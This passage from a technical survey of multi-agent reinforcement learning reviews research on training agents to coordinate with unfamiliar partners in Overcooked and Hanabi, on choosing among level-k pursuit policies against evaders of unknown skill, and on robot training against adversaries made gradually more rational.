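As an opponent curriculum, this has only two stages, one to produce the partners and one to train a new agent with them. The seeds are meant to give the partners different habits, and the checkpoints are meant to give them different levels of skill. The self-play runs already produce the checkpoints, so they require no extra training. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

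To find out what the checkpoints contributed, Strouse and colleagues trained another version with only the 32 finished partners. They also tried varying the size of the partners' networks and giving only some of them memory. The table shows average deliveries per episode across the five kitchens when the agents were paired with bots they had not trained with.

| Test partner | Three checkpoints | Finished partners only | Three checkpoints, varied networks | Finished partners only, varied networks |
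|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

The tests in the last two rows favour training with checkpoints, because the test partners resemble those in training. Even the "varied self-play agents" are one third untrained and one third half-trained. The first row is better evidence. Without the checkpoints, the agent made fewer than half as many deliveries when paired with the imitation of human players. Varied networks recovered some of this loss but added nothing when the checkpoints were present.

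Removing the checkpoints also cuts the number of partners from 96 to 32, but that probably didn't cause the drop. With only four self-play agents, and so 12 partners of mixed skill, the full method still made 8.4 deliveries with the imitation bot, so those 12 were more useful than the 32 experts.

It is less clear that skill itself made the difference. An untrained chef cooks badly, wanders about, gets in the way and leaves every job to its partner, so the checkpoints add variety in behaviour as well as in skill. The experiment also removed the untrained and half-trained partners together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

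### Games with people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with a series of agents and earned 10 cents per dish. The average bonus was $6.74, which corresponds to about 3.4 dishes a game. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent trained with an imitation of human players. They also delivered significantly more than teams with the version that lacked checkpoints, consistent with the earlier tests with bots.

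People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to all the others, but the preference over the agent trained on human data was only just significant ($p = 0.047$). That agent had learned from only about half of a set of 25 recorded games.

The players' movements suggest why checkpoints helped. People stood still much of the time, which agents trained only with experts had rarely encountered. People and the fictitious co-play agent used both cooking pots about equally, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

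Imitation bots can't fully replace such studies. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how imitation models and real players shared the cooking and deliveries in three kitchens. The models did not cover the full range of human play, so an agent could do well with them and still fail with some people.

### Partners who all do the same job

Different checkpoints of one agent may differ in skill but not in strategy. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tried to create partners that differ in strategy. A language model writes many descriptions of ways to play, such as specialising in loading onions into the pot, then selects the best ones and writes a program for each. A second model judges from trial games whether the program behaves as described, and a third suggests corrections. This repeats until the program is good enough or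 the attempts run out. On average, the finished programs followed their descriptions in about two thirds of trial games.

A new agent then trains with these frozen partners, playing more episodes with the ones it does worst with. With four partners, it plays 40% of episodes with the hardest and 10% with the easiest.

Teiletche and colleagues compared this with self-play partners, with fictitious co-play, and with two other methods that seek variety. Maximum entropy population training (MEP) gives the partners a bonus for the entropy of their average policy $\bar\pi$. For $K$ partners, this splits into two parts:

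$$H(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\pi_k) + \text{JSD}(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K)$$

The first part measures how random each partner is, and the second measures how much the partners disagree, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The other method, CoMeDi, rewards each new partner for doing well with itself and badly with the existing partners. To discourage plain sabotage, it also makes the new partner finish games that started with an existing partner.

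The four test tasks included Overcooked, in one large kitchen, and a rendezvous task in which two agents score 2 points for meeting at the same landmark, out of four. Each task had four held-out partners, all hand-written bots. In the table, "worst" is a trained agent's score with whichever held-out partner it did worst with, averaged over five training runs.

| Training partners | Overcooked, average | Overcooked, worst | Rendezvous, average | Rendezvous, worst |
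|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 63.4 | 0.0 | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| Fictitious co-play | 40.5 | 0.0 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| MEP | 33.8 | 2.3 | 1.45 | 0.62 |
| CoMeDi | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| PopGen | 120.9 | 31.2 | 1.70 | 1.41 |

In the kitchen, self-play and fictitious co-play both scored zero with the two held-out partners that only served soup. None of the 20 self-play agents used as training partners ever served a soup when playing with a copy of itself. They mostly fetched onions and loaded them into the pot, so the agents that trained with them learned to do the remaining work and never loaded an onion. With a held-out partner that filled the pot and started it, self-play scored 242 and fictitious co-play scored 150. Earlier checkpoints couldn't help because they were less skilled versions of the same onion-loading agents.

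This was a weak version of fictitious co-play, with four self-play agents instead of 32 and 4 million training steps instead of a billion, so the original method might still succeed in this kitchen. The result does show that training with partners of different skill levels cannot expose an agent to a role that none of them plays.

The failure in the rendezvous task has a different cause. Each self-play agent usually prefers one landmark, and four agents covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. Random choice would cover about 2.7, so the gaps are no larger than chance would produce. If 32 agents chose at random, the probability that at least one landmark would be missed is about 0.04%. More seeds should therefore solve the rendezvous problem, but they might not have helped in the kitchen, where every seed had produced an onion-loader.

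PopGen's average in the kitchen is higher than CoMeDi's only because of one partner, which fills and starts the pot. With that partner, PopGen's agents scored 341 and CoMeDi's scored 81. With the other three, PopGen averaged 47 and CoMeDi 88. PopGen's worst-case score is also higher, because CoMeDi scored just 11 with a partner that only loads onions. But PopGen's worst-case scores have a standard deviation of 44.6, larger than their mean, so at least one of the five runs must have scored below 12.

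The choice of test partners probably also helped PopGen. Teiletche and colleagues wrote these bots in advance and kept them from the language models, but most of them do one narrow job, much like the specialists PopGen generates. No people took part, and the researchers acknowledge that only a human study can show whether the method helps agents work with people.

### How many partners are enough

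In Strouse and colleagues' experiments, raising the number of self-play agents from 4 to 32 increased deliveries with the imitation bot from 8.4 to 10.6. Raising it to 128 gave 10.8, a difference within the variation between runs.

Teiletche and colleagues found that far fewer partners were enough if they were chosen for variety. They kept the training budget fixed and filled eight partner slots with between one and eight distinct programs. With one or two programs, every trained agent scored about zero with at least one held-out partner. From three upwards, the worst-case score rose sharply, averaging 39 at best. The average score improved little after four. That makes sense in a kitchen with only a few jobs, but a richer task would probably need more partners.

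Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, studied larger populations in Hanabi. Normally every partner needs its own network, and under the memory limits they set, two earlier methods could fit only one partner in the five-player game. Their method uses one shared network with a small separate output module for each partner, so each extra partner needs much less memory. They call it "population-size-free", but the designer still chooses the size of the population.

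They tested the resulting agents in five-player Hanabi with 40 self-play agents from other methods. The average score was 6.2 after training with 2 partners, 11.4 with 5, 11.4 with 8 and 9.1 with 15. Two other methods, run on the same shared network, also peaked at 8 partners and declined at 15. Hui and colleagues do not explain the decline. It may happen because each partner gets less practice when more of them share the same amount of training.

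Adding partners also doesn't help if they all behave alike. When Hui and colleagues removed the part of the objective that pushes the modules apart, the partners soon chose the same action as one another in almost every situation. The agent still scored well in training, but did badly with partners it hadn't trained with.

### Working out who the partner is

An agent trained with varied partners may still treat them all the same. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that this happens because a fixed compromise is easier to learn than several strategies and a way to choose between them. They illustrate the problem with a 16-round game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals, using a code that differs from one Alice to another. Bob then guesses the number or passes. He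 gains a point for a correct guess, loses one for a wrong guess and scores nothing for passing. After each round, he learns the number.

If every code gives each number its own signal, Bob could average about 12 points by passing whenever a signal is new and remembering the answer. But in the experiment, a single agent trained with many different Alices failed to adapt to their codes. Ni and colleagues did better by training a specialist Bob for each kind of Alice and choosing among the specialists during play.

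Their method groups partners by how well they cooperate. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two players from training run $A$, and likewise for run $B$, the similarity of the two runs is

$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2)+J(B_1,B_2)}$$

A value of 1 means that swapping partners does not reduce performance on average. A specialist trains with each group. During play, another network estimates the partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the agent uses the specialist whose group fits best. In Overcooked, this method beat a single agent trained with the whole population, and the advantage grew with the number of training partners.

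*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, an agent that can also respond when a partner changes strategy during a game. The system sorts recorded play into $K$ types and learns to predict each type's next action. It gives type $c$ a weight $w_c$, which it updates after every action:

$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\eta \ell_j}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

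Here $\ell_c$ is large if type $c$ was unlikely to take the action that the partner took, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, this is Bayes' rule. A positive $\alpha$ keeps every weight above zero, so the weight of a type that seemed ruled out can rise again quickly. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version with $\alpha = 0$ did not detect the change and scored lower in the second half.

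They also tested two populations of training partners in a harder version of the game with two recipes and timed orders. One population had 24 checkpoints from eight self-play agents, as in fictitious co-play. The other had 24 agents trained with different preferences for particular jobs. The table compares plain best responses to each population with TALENTS and GAMMA, which both used only the checkpoints. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced GAMMA in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. It learns from recorded play to generate new partners, but does not sort them into types. The scores are averages across 12 held-out bots.

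| Kitchen | Best response to checkpoints | Best response to varied preferences | GAMMA, from checkpoints | TALENTS, from checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 427 | 470 | 617 | 710 |
| Hallway | 366 | 454 | 538 | 636 |
| Ring | 289 | 640 | 395 | 596 |
| Forced coordination | 56 | 79 | 38 | 34 |

With the same number of partners, the plain best response scored higher in every kitchen when it trained with partners of varied preferences than with partners of graded skill. But the difference is clearly larger than the margin of error only in the ring kitchen, and the test bots were also agents with varied preferences. In three kitchens, TALENTS did much better than the plain best response to the same checkpoints. GAMMA's scores suggest that generating extra partners accounts for part of this improvement.

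Both methods did worse than the plain best response in forced coordination, where neither chef can make soup alone. The researchers suspect that many of the generated partners were too unskilled to be useful there. The learner may benefit from practicing with bad partners it can work around, but it learns little from them when every delivery depends on them. That may also be why beginners did more harm in Hanabi than in most kitchens.

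The researchers then had 119 people play three four-minute rounds, each with a different agent. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA or the plain best response. People also rated teamwork with TALENTS as more fluent than teamwork with the plain best response, and they trusted TALENTS more.

### New kitchens in place of new partners

All of these agents trained in the kitchens where they were later tested. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained one agent through self-play across randomly generated kitchens, using a system that can produce about $10^{17}$ layouts. The agent had no partner population, but it outperformed population-trained agents in cross-play and scored higher than they did with real people. A plausible reason is that a habit such as "always walk clockwise"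 is less useful when the kitchen keeps changing, so the agent has to respond to what it sees.

The choice of kitchens can also become a curriculum. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) generated 6,000 layouts and compared ways of choosing which ones to train on. Choosing by the team's score worked better than choosing by regret. The tests used five new kitchens, with a bot tuned to human data standing in for human partners.

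Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined generated kitchens with fictitious co-play. They trained six self-play agents across generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late checkpoints of each. They then trained a new agent with these checkpoints as partners, also in generated kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what its partner will do.

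They first tried this in a small foraging task, where both agents must stand on the same one of two goals. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved to new positions. The method of Jha and colleagues handled new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as the combined method. Varied environments therefore don't always remove private habits. A rule such as "go to the left-hand goal" could work wherever the goals are, but only with a partner who follows the same rule.

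In Overcooked, 73 people each played one short game with each of six agents, in either the ring kitchen or one other standard kitchen. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than those with any other, including agents from fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi and the method of Jha and colleagues. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The new agent had never seen the test kitchen, although the population-trained agents had trained in it.

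Varied kitchens are a more likely explanation for this result than more varied partners. The partners' diversity, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, was 0.30, about the same as in fictitious co-play (0.31) and well below CoMeDi's (0.43). The prediction task probably mattered too. Jha and colleagues had tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens using a standard network, without much success. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, cross-play scores between agents dropped clearly. They didn't test that version with people, so the human study doesn't separate the effect of varied kitchens from that of the prediction task.

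Graded skill still seems to have been useful. A simple classifier could tell from the new agent's internal state whether its partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The same test failed on the agent trained without a partner population. When the new agent played with people, the classifier's estimates loosely matched their reported experience of Overcooked. The agent also changed its behavior according to its partner's skill. In one situation in the ring kitchen, it was holding an onion beside a pot that contained one onion, while a pot farther away contained two. It used the nearer pot when its partner was skilled, apparently expecting the partner to add the last onion, but tended to complete the soup in the farther pot itself when its partner was unskilled.

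## Pursuit and evasion: facing an opponent of unknown level

An opponent curriculum produces a policy for each opponent level, and the designer can keep them all. If the agent knew its opponent's level in advance, it could use the policy trained against that level. Usually it doesn't know the level, so it has to pick a policy, watch how the opponent behaves, and perhaps switch partway through. Several research groups have studied this problem in pursuit games, where one side tries to catch the other before it escapes.

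### Overestimating an opponent

Earlier experiments in simpler games show what a wrong guess can cost. Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, built the levels into a single learner. Their "threatened Markov decision process" adds a forecast of the opponent's next action to the usual single-agent problem. The agent learns a value $Q(s,a,b)$ for its own action $a$ and the opponent's action $b$ in state $s$, then averages over the forecast $p$:

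$$Q(s,a) = \sum_b p(b \mid s)\, Q(s,a,b)$$

A level-1 agent predicts its opponent's next action from how often the opponent has chosen each action so far. A level-2 agent simulates a level-1 learner in the opponent's place and predicts what that learner would do. All learning happens during play, without separate training stages.

*Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which an agent chooses between two boxes, one worth 50 points and the other −50. An adversary keeps a running average of the agent's choices and puts the prize in the box that the agent has chosen less. An ordinary learner that ignored the adversary averaged about −20 points, a level-1 agent that gave more weight to recent moves averaged 0, and a level-2 agent averaged about 40. The level-2 agent did well even though it wrongly modelled the adversary as a level-1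 learner.

Other errors did more harm. A level-3 agent, which assumes a level-2 opponent, beat a level-2 opponent but failed to exploit a weaker level-1 opponent. To fix this, the agent kept a model of each level and counted how often each model correctly predicted the opponent's move. It soon gave most of the weight to the right model.

A 2026 revision of the paper adds tests with the game of Chicken, where each player wants the other to back down. If one player backs down, that player gets −2 and the other gets 1. If neither does, both get −4. A level-2 agent made one learning opponent back down. Against another, designed to steer its rival's learning, neither player backed down and both got −4. An agent that kept several opponent models backed down and got −2, the best available score against an opponent that never backs down.

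In all these experiments, the agent could see the opponent's action and reward after every round. A pursuer has much less information about its target when it loses sight of it behind a building.

### Guessing the level during a chase

The obvious rule is to estimate the opponent's level and play the best response to it. Guan, Maity and colleagues (2020), in *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games*, used this rule in a game between two aircraft in gusty wind, on an 18 by 18 grid with full visibility. The evader tries to reach one of two exits. For each possible level, the agent calculates how probable the movements it has seen would be:

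$$P(s_0, \dots, s_N \mid k) = \prod_{n=0}^{N-1} P(s_{n+1} \mid s_n, k)$$

Here $s_n$ is the positions of both aircraft at step $n$. The agent assumes its opponent plays at the level $k$ that makes this product largest, and plays one level higher, up to its own maximum.

High levels were hard to tell apart because their policies chose the same moves in many positions. For the same reason, a wrong guess about the opponent's level had little effect on the win rate. Against a level-2 evader, pursuers at levels 1 to 6 won between 47.6% and 51.7% of 1,500 games. Level 3, the best response, won most often, but the margin of error on each figure is about 2.5 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

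An evader can also mislead the pursuer. In one game, a level-3 evader headed for the right exit until the level-2 pursuer moved to defend it, then turned back and escaped through the left exit.

A wrong guess about the opponent's level did far more harm in the game described in *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments* (Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues, 2025). Two drones pursue a third in a city where buildings and trees block their view. The researchers trained one pursuit policy against a level-0 evader and another against a level-1 evader. They then added a classifier, a network that estimates the evader's level from the pursuers' observations, and let the team switch policies based on that estimate. The table shows how often the pursuers won.

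| Starting policy trained against | Evader in the test | No switching | Switching by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Level 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Level 0 | Level 1 | 3% | 28% |
| Level 1 | Level 1 | 60% | 45% |
| Level 1 | Level 0 | 10% | 18% |

If both evaders are equally common, a team that always knew the evader's level would win 70% of games. A team that started with the level-0 policy and used the classifier would win 54%, up from 41.5% without it. But a team that started with the other policy and used the classifier would win only 31.5%, slightly less than the 35% it would win without it.

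The classifier was 98% accurate in training, on games where the pursuers kept the same policy throughout. In real use, the pursuers switched policies mid-game, and the classifier took longer to recognise the evader because these games were unlike the ones it had trained on.

### Nine levels of evader

*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem with a much larger library. Two pursuers chase one evader on a 25 by 25 grid and share everything they see. One pursuer flies above the buildings and sees a wide area below. The other flies at the evader's height and sees less, but only it can catch the evader. Some obstacles block everyone's view, while trees hide the evader only from above. Some places are open only to the evader.

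The evader knows its destination, but the pursuers don't know where it started or where it is going. An episode ends when the pursuers catch the evader, when the evader reaches its destination, or after 100 steps. The pursuers earn 1 point for a capture, discounted by 1% per step, so a capture at step 50 is worth about 0.6. Their average return therefore depends on how often and how quickly they catch the evader.

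The level-0 evader mixes a shortest-path planner with random movement in ten proportions. The researchers then trained evaders at levels 1 to 8, and a pursuit policy against each of the nine evader levels. This took 17 stages of 20 million steps each. Before each stage, they slightly perturbed the opponent, presumably so that the new policy wouldn't rely on the opponent's exact behaviour.

At the start of each test episode, the simulator draws an evader level and keeps it fixed. The pursuers don't see the level and can switch to any of their nine policies at every step. Kalanther and colleagues compared three ways of choosing:

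- **A classifier trained offline** learns from recorded games in which both sides kept one policy throughout. At each step, the team uses the policy trained against the most likely level.
- **A classifier trained on its own play** works the same way, but learns from games in which its own estimates determined the team's policy.
- **A selector trained on reward** learns by reinforcement learning, with the nine policies as its possible actions. It doesn't have to estimate the level at all.

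If $w_k$ is the probability of meeting level $k$ and $J(\mu, k)$ is the average return of selector $\mu$ against that level, the selector maximises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{8} w_k\, J(\mu, k)$$

whereas both classifiers maximise the accuracy of their estimates.

The selector's return was 19.8% higher than that of the offline classifier and 11.2% higher than that of the classifier trained on its own play. The second classifier's return was therefore about 8% higher than the first's. The second classifier was also more accurate, and its accuracy generally rose during an episode, while the offline classifier's accuracy began to fall after about five steps.

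The amount of data may explain part of the gap between the classifiers. Kalanther and colleagues report equal training budgets of 40 million steps, but the offline dataset they describe has only about 4 million. Still, a lack of data alone wouldn't easily explain why the offline classifier became less accurate as it saw more of the episode. The more likely explanation is that switching created situations missing from the recorded games, as in the 2025 experiment.

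### Why the matching policy can be the wrong choice

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of the level can lead to a bad choice. Take the win rates without switching from the table above, and suppose the evader has a 47% chance of being level 0. Level 1 is more likely, so a classifier would choose the policy trained against level 1, which would win $0.47 \times 10 + 0.53 \times 60 = 36.5\%$ of the time. The policy trained against level 0 would win $0.47 \times 80 + 0.53 \times 3 = 39.2\%$. With nine levels, the most likely one may have a probability of only 20%, and a policy that does fairly well against the other eight could be a much better choice.

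Certainty about the level doesn't fully solve the problem either. From the start of an episode, the policy trained against the evader's actual level had a win rate 32% higher on average than the alternatives, but the selector often chose a different policy. Late in an episode, it used the matching policy no more often than if it had picked at random from the nine policies.

The policies chose quite different actions, with an average total variation distance of 0.55 out of a possible 1. This counts against the possible explanation that they were interchangeable.

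Kalanther and colleagues argue instead that a policy is a best response only in the kinds of situation it met in training. Each pursuit policy learned from episodes it played from the start. If it takes over at step 40, the drones may be in places where it would never have sent them, and it has had little or no practice playing from there. The Hanabi agents that misjudged unfamiliar situations had a similar problem.

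To test this, the researchers let a classifier choose the policies for the first part of an episode, then revealed the evader's true level and used the matching policy for the rest. If the reveal came at the start, the team played the best response throughout. The team's return fell rapidly as the reveal came later, and after a long enough delay it was lower than the selector's, although the selector never learned the true level.

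This delayed-reveal test supports their explanation but doesn't rule out another. With a very late reveal, the classifier controls nearly the whole episode, and it already did worse than the selector. So some of the decline would occur even if the matching policy were still the best choice when it took over. A more direct test would be to save the game at the reveal and finish it from there with each of the nine policies in turn.

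### One policy against the whole mixture

The selector resembles the driver in Köprülü and Yıldız's study that picked a level at every step. Kalanther and colleagues also made a comparison that the driving study lacked. They trained a single pursuit policy to choose movements directly, against the same mixture of nine evaders, and it earned about the same return as the selector.

In principle, the direct policy can do at least as well as the selector, because a single policy could learn any sequence of movements the selector produces by switching among the nine policies. The library can help only by making learning easier, and it did. The selector needed 60% fewer steps at this stage to reach comparable performance.

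The saving is small compared with the number of steps used to train the library. The 17 stages took 340 million steps, and the budget for training the selector was another 40 million. If the direct policy needed all of its own 40 million, the selector saved about 24 million, or 6% of the total.

Kalanther and colleagues leave the library's training steps out of the comparison because the direct policy also trains against the library's evaders. This is mostly fair, since those evaders needed pursuers to train against. But no evader trained against the last pursuit policy, the response to level 8, so a designer who wanted only the direct policy could skip training it and save 20 million steps. Counting those steps would nearly cancel the selector's advantage.

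A selector makes more sense if the library already exists, or if a single policy struggles to learn several strategies at once. A single policy did struggle in the signalling game of Ni and colleagues, where specialists did better than one agent trained with everybody. That didn't happen here, perhaps because pursuing one evader well has a lot in common with pursuing another.

### Evaders from outside the library

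The evaders in the 2026 tests all came from the training hierarchy, and the selector had practised against each one. The experiment therefore shows how to handle uncertainty about which familiar opponent is present, but not how the team would do against an evader from another training run, a human pilot, or a new adversary trained to escape the finished selector. The selector also never faced an evader that changed level during an episode.

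A team could at least try to notice when an opponent is unfamiliar. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that tracks its win rate over recent games. If the rate falls below a threshold, the agent treats the opponent as new and trains a response to it. The threshold can be no higher than the lowest win rate that any stored policy achieves against the opponent it is meant for. If a team wins at least 60% of those games, the probability of five losses in a row is at most about 1%, so a long losing streak would be a fairly clear warning. But the evader would have escaped five times by then, and the new training works only if the opponent keeps its strategy fixed while the agent learns.

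*R2PS* (2025) trains pursuers for the worst case instead of guessing the evader's level. The pursuers train against evasion strategies computed by dynamic programming for an evader that can predict their next moves. When the evader is out of sight, they track every place it could be. On maps of real places that it had not trained on, the resulting policy outperformed one that an earlier method had trained on those same maps. However, a worst-case policy can miss chances against weaker evaders.

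## Simulated robots: adversaries made gradually more rational

The opponents in the pursuit games represented ones the agent might really meet. A walking robot may have no opponent but still face model mismatch if the physics changes. Some researchers therefore invent an adversary for training in simulation, a second agent that pushes the robot and tries to make it fail. They later deploy the robot without the adversary, hoping it will cope better with unfamiliar physics.

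### A zero-sum game in place of a better simulator

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) builds on the idea described earlier that a push can have much the same effect as a change in friction. Nobody can list every way a simulator might be wrong, but an adversary that applies forces can imitate many of the errors, and it is trained to find the most damaging ones.

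Write $J(\mu,\nu)$ for the robot's expected return when it follows policy $\mu$ and the adversary follows policy $\nu$. The adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed, so the two play a zero-sum game:

$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\; J(\mu,\nu)$$

The robot trains for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary trains against the frozen robot, and the two keep alternating. This is iterated best response with stages too short for either side to finish learning its best response.

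The designer decides where the adversary may push and how hard. In a task where a cart must keep a pole upright, the adversary learned to push the pole in the direction the cart was already moving. The cart then had to go faster to stay under the pole, and risked running out of track. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. Compared with ordinarily trained robots, those trained with an adversary coped better with changes in body mass and floor friction, and with a new adversary trained against the finished policy. They also had higher average returns when nothing disturbed them. The best policies from the two methods had more similar returns (3,590 and 3,614 for a one-legged hopping robot), so part of the higher average probably came from fewer failed training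 runs.

### Why a strong adversary can stop learning

At the start of training, the robot can't walk and falls over even when nothing pushes it. If the adversary can push hard enough to knock it down whatever it does, good and bad actions earn the same reward, so the robot can't learn which actions are better. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable. Small forces avoid this problem but prepare the robot less well.

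In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 50,000 moments from the adversarial training of a simulated two-legged runner. They found that it spent much of its time hardly moving, with its torso low and tilted, so it was getting practice at falling rather than running.

The natural remedy is to begin with a weaker adversary, either one that uses less force or one that uses the same force less skilfully. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) varies the adversary's skill, using a method called Quantal Adversarial RL.

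### Temperature as a measure of rationality

In a quantal response, a player chooses better actions more often but not always. If action $a$ has value $Q(a)$ to the player, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the temperature. Suppose the adversary has two possible pushes with values 1 and 0. It picks the better one with probability 0.52 at a temperature of 10, 0.73 at a temperature of 1, and 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.1. High temperatures give nearly random play, and as the temperature approaches zero the choice becomes a best response.

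When both players choose this way and each values its actions correctly given how the other actually plays, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. Quantal players have correct beliefs about each other but respond imprecisely, whereas a level-k player responds exactly to a mistaken belief about the other player.

A reinforcement learning algorithm can produce quantal responses by rewarding unpredictability. Reddi and colleagues give each player a bonus for the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of its own policy:

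$$\text{robot:}\;\; \max_{\mu}\,\big[J(\mu,\nu) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\mu)\big] \qquad \text{adversary:}\;\; \max_{\nu}\,\big[\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\nu) - J(\mu,\nu)\big]$$

If $\alpha$ is large, the adversary gains more from being unpredictable than from lowering the robot's return, so it pushes at random. Random pushes partly cancel out over time, which makes them easier to withstand than aimed pushes of the same strength. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the adversary's only goal is to lower the robot's return, as in the 2017 method. The learning algorithm separately adjusts the robot's own temperature, $\beta$.

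Whether a temperature counts as high depends on the size of the rewards. Reddi and colleagues describe a curriculum that begins with a completely irrational adversary, but their settings give an average starting temperature of only 0.05, falling towards 0.001. At 0.05, an adversary choosing between two pushes whose values differ by 0.05 picks the better one 73% of the time. If the values differ by 1, it almost always picks the better one. The adversary therefore starts out nearly random only when a single push makes very little difference.

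### Letting the robot's progress set the pace

A fixed schedule might lower the temperature before the robot is ready. Quantal Adversarial RL instead draws temperatures from a distribution $p_\omega$ and updates that distribution after each round of training. It solves

$$\min_{\omega}\; D_{\text{KL}}(p_\omega \,\|\, p^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim p_\omega}[J(\alpha)] \ge \xi, \quad D_{\text{KL}}(p_\omega \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) \le \epsilon$$

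where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $p^*$ is a target distribution concentrated near zero. The update moves the temperatures as close to the target as two limits allow. The robot's expected return has to stay above a threshold $\xi$, and the new distribution can't differ too much from the old one. To check the threshold without training at the new temperatures, the method reweights returns from recent episodes by how likely the new distribution is to draw each temperature.

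In the hopping task, the temperature fell while the robot's return was above a threshold, and rose or stayed level when the return dropped below it. The threshold was only 5, although a robot can earn up to 1 point in each of an episode's 500 steps. Such a low threshold guards against collapse but doesn't require the robot to master one adversary before meeting a more rational one.

The limit $\epsilon$ on each change also matters. When Reddi and colleagues set it too high, the adversary's behaviour changed too abruptly for the robot to adapt. Setting it too low left the adversary not fully rational at the end of training, and the robot coped less well with changed physics. This suggests that random pushes alone don't account for the benefit.

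### Fresh adversaries and changed physics

Reddi and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated control tasks, including balancing poles, reaching with an arm, and running on two or four legs. They trained each method ten times per task. In the performance test, they stopped training each robot and trained a new adversary against it. In the robustness test, they removed the adversary and changed physical properties such as mass and friction. The table gives average changes relative to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, trained without an adversary.

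| Training method | What changes during training | Fresh adversary | Changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust adversarial RL (2017) | no planned change | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Adversarial RL with noisy updates | no planned change | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Curriculum Adversarial Training | force, on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force curriculum | force, paced by the robot's return | −14.7% | −3.3% |
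| Quantal Adversarial RL | rationality, paced by the robot's return | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Robots trained against an adversary with the 2017 method did worse against a new adversary than robots trained without one. Reddi and colleagues had deliberately let the adversary apply strong forces, which seem to have prevented many robots from learning the task properly. The damage was especially clear when a cart had to swing a pole upright and was rewarded only after succeeding, because the adversary could easily keep it from ever earning a reward.

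Quantal Adversarial RL avoided this loss, but its 4.2% gain over ordinary training is small. The average percentage gain was much larger when the physics changed, though a single task on which ordinary training scores close to zero can greatly inflate that average.

The force curriculum is the most informative comparison. It uses the same rule to set the pace, but raises a cap on the adversary's force instead of lowering its temperature. It did worse than ordinary training on both tests, so starting with an easier adversary isn't enough. Perhaps a robot that has trained only against light pushes learns a way of moving that fails under heavy ones, whereas a clumsy adversary can push hard from the start. The methods that use a fixed force schedule or noisy updates are harder to compare, because their adversaries interfere with the robot's motors instead of pushing its body.

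In a separate experiment, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it from one side. The 2017 method settled on a poor policy. With Quantal Adversarial RL, the robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move forward with the others. It still reached the goal when the wind was four times as strong as in training. Of the other methods, only the force curriculum sometimes succeeded at this, despite its poor results elsewhere. The test only made the wind stronger, so it doesn't show how the robot would handle a different kind of disturbance.

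Wu and colleagues later ran several of these methods again on four tasks, with five seeds each. Against a fresh adversary, Quantal Adversarial RL and the 2017 method were practically level:

| Task | 2017 method | Quantal Adversarial RL | Method of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
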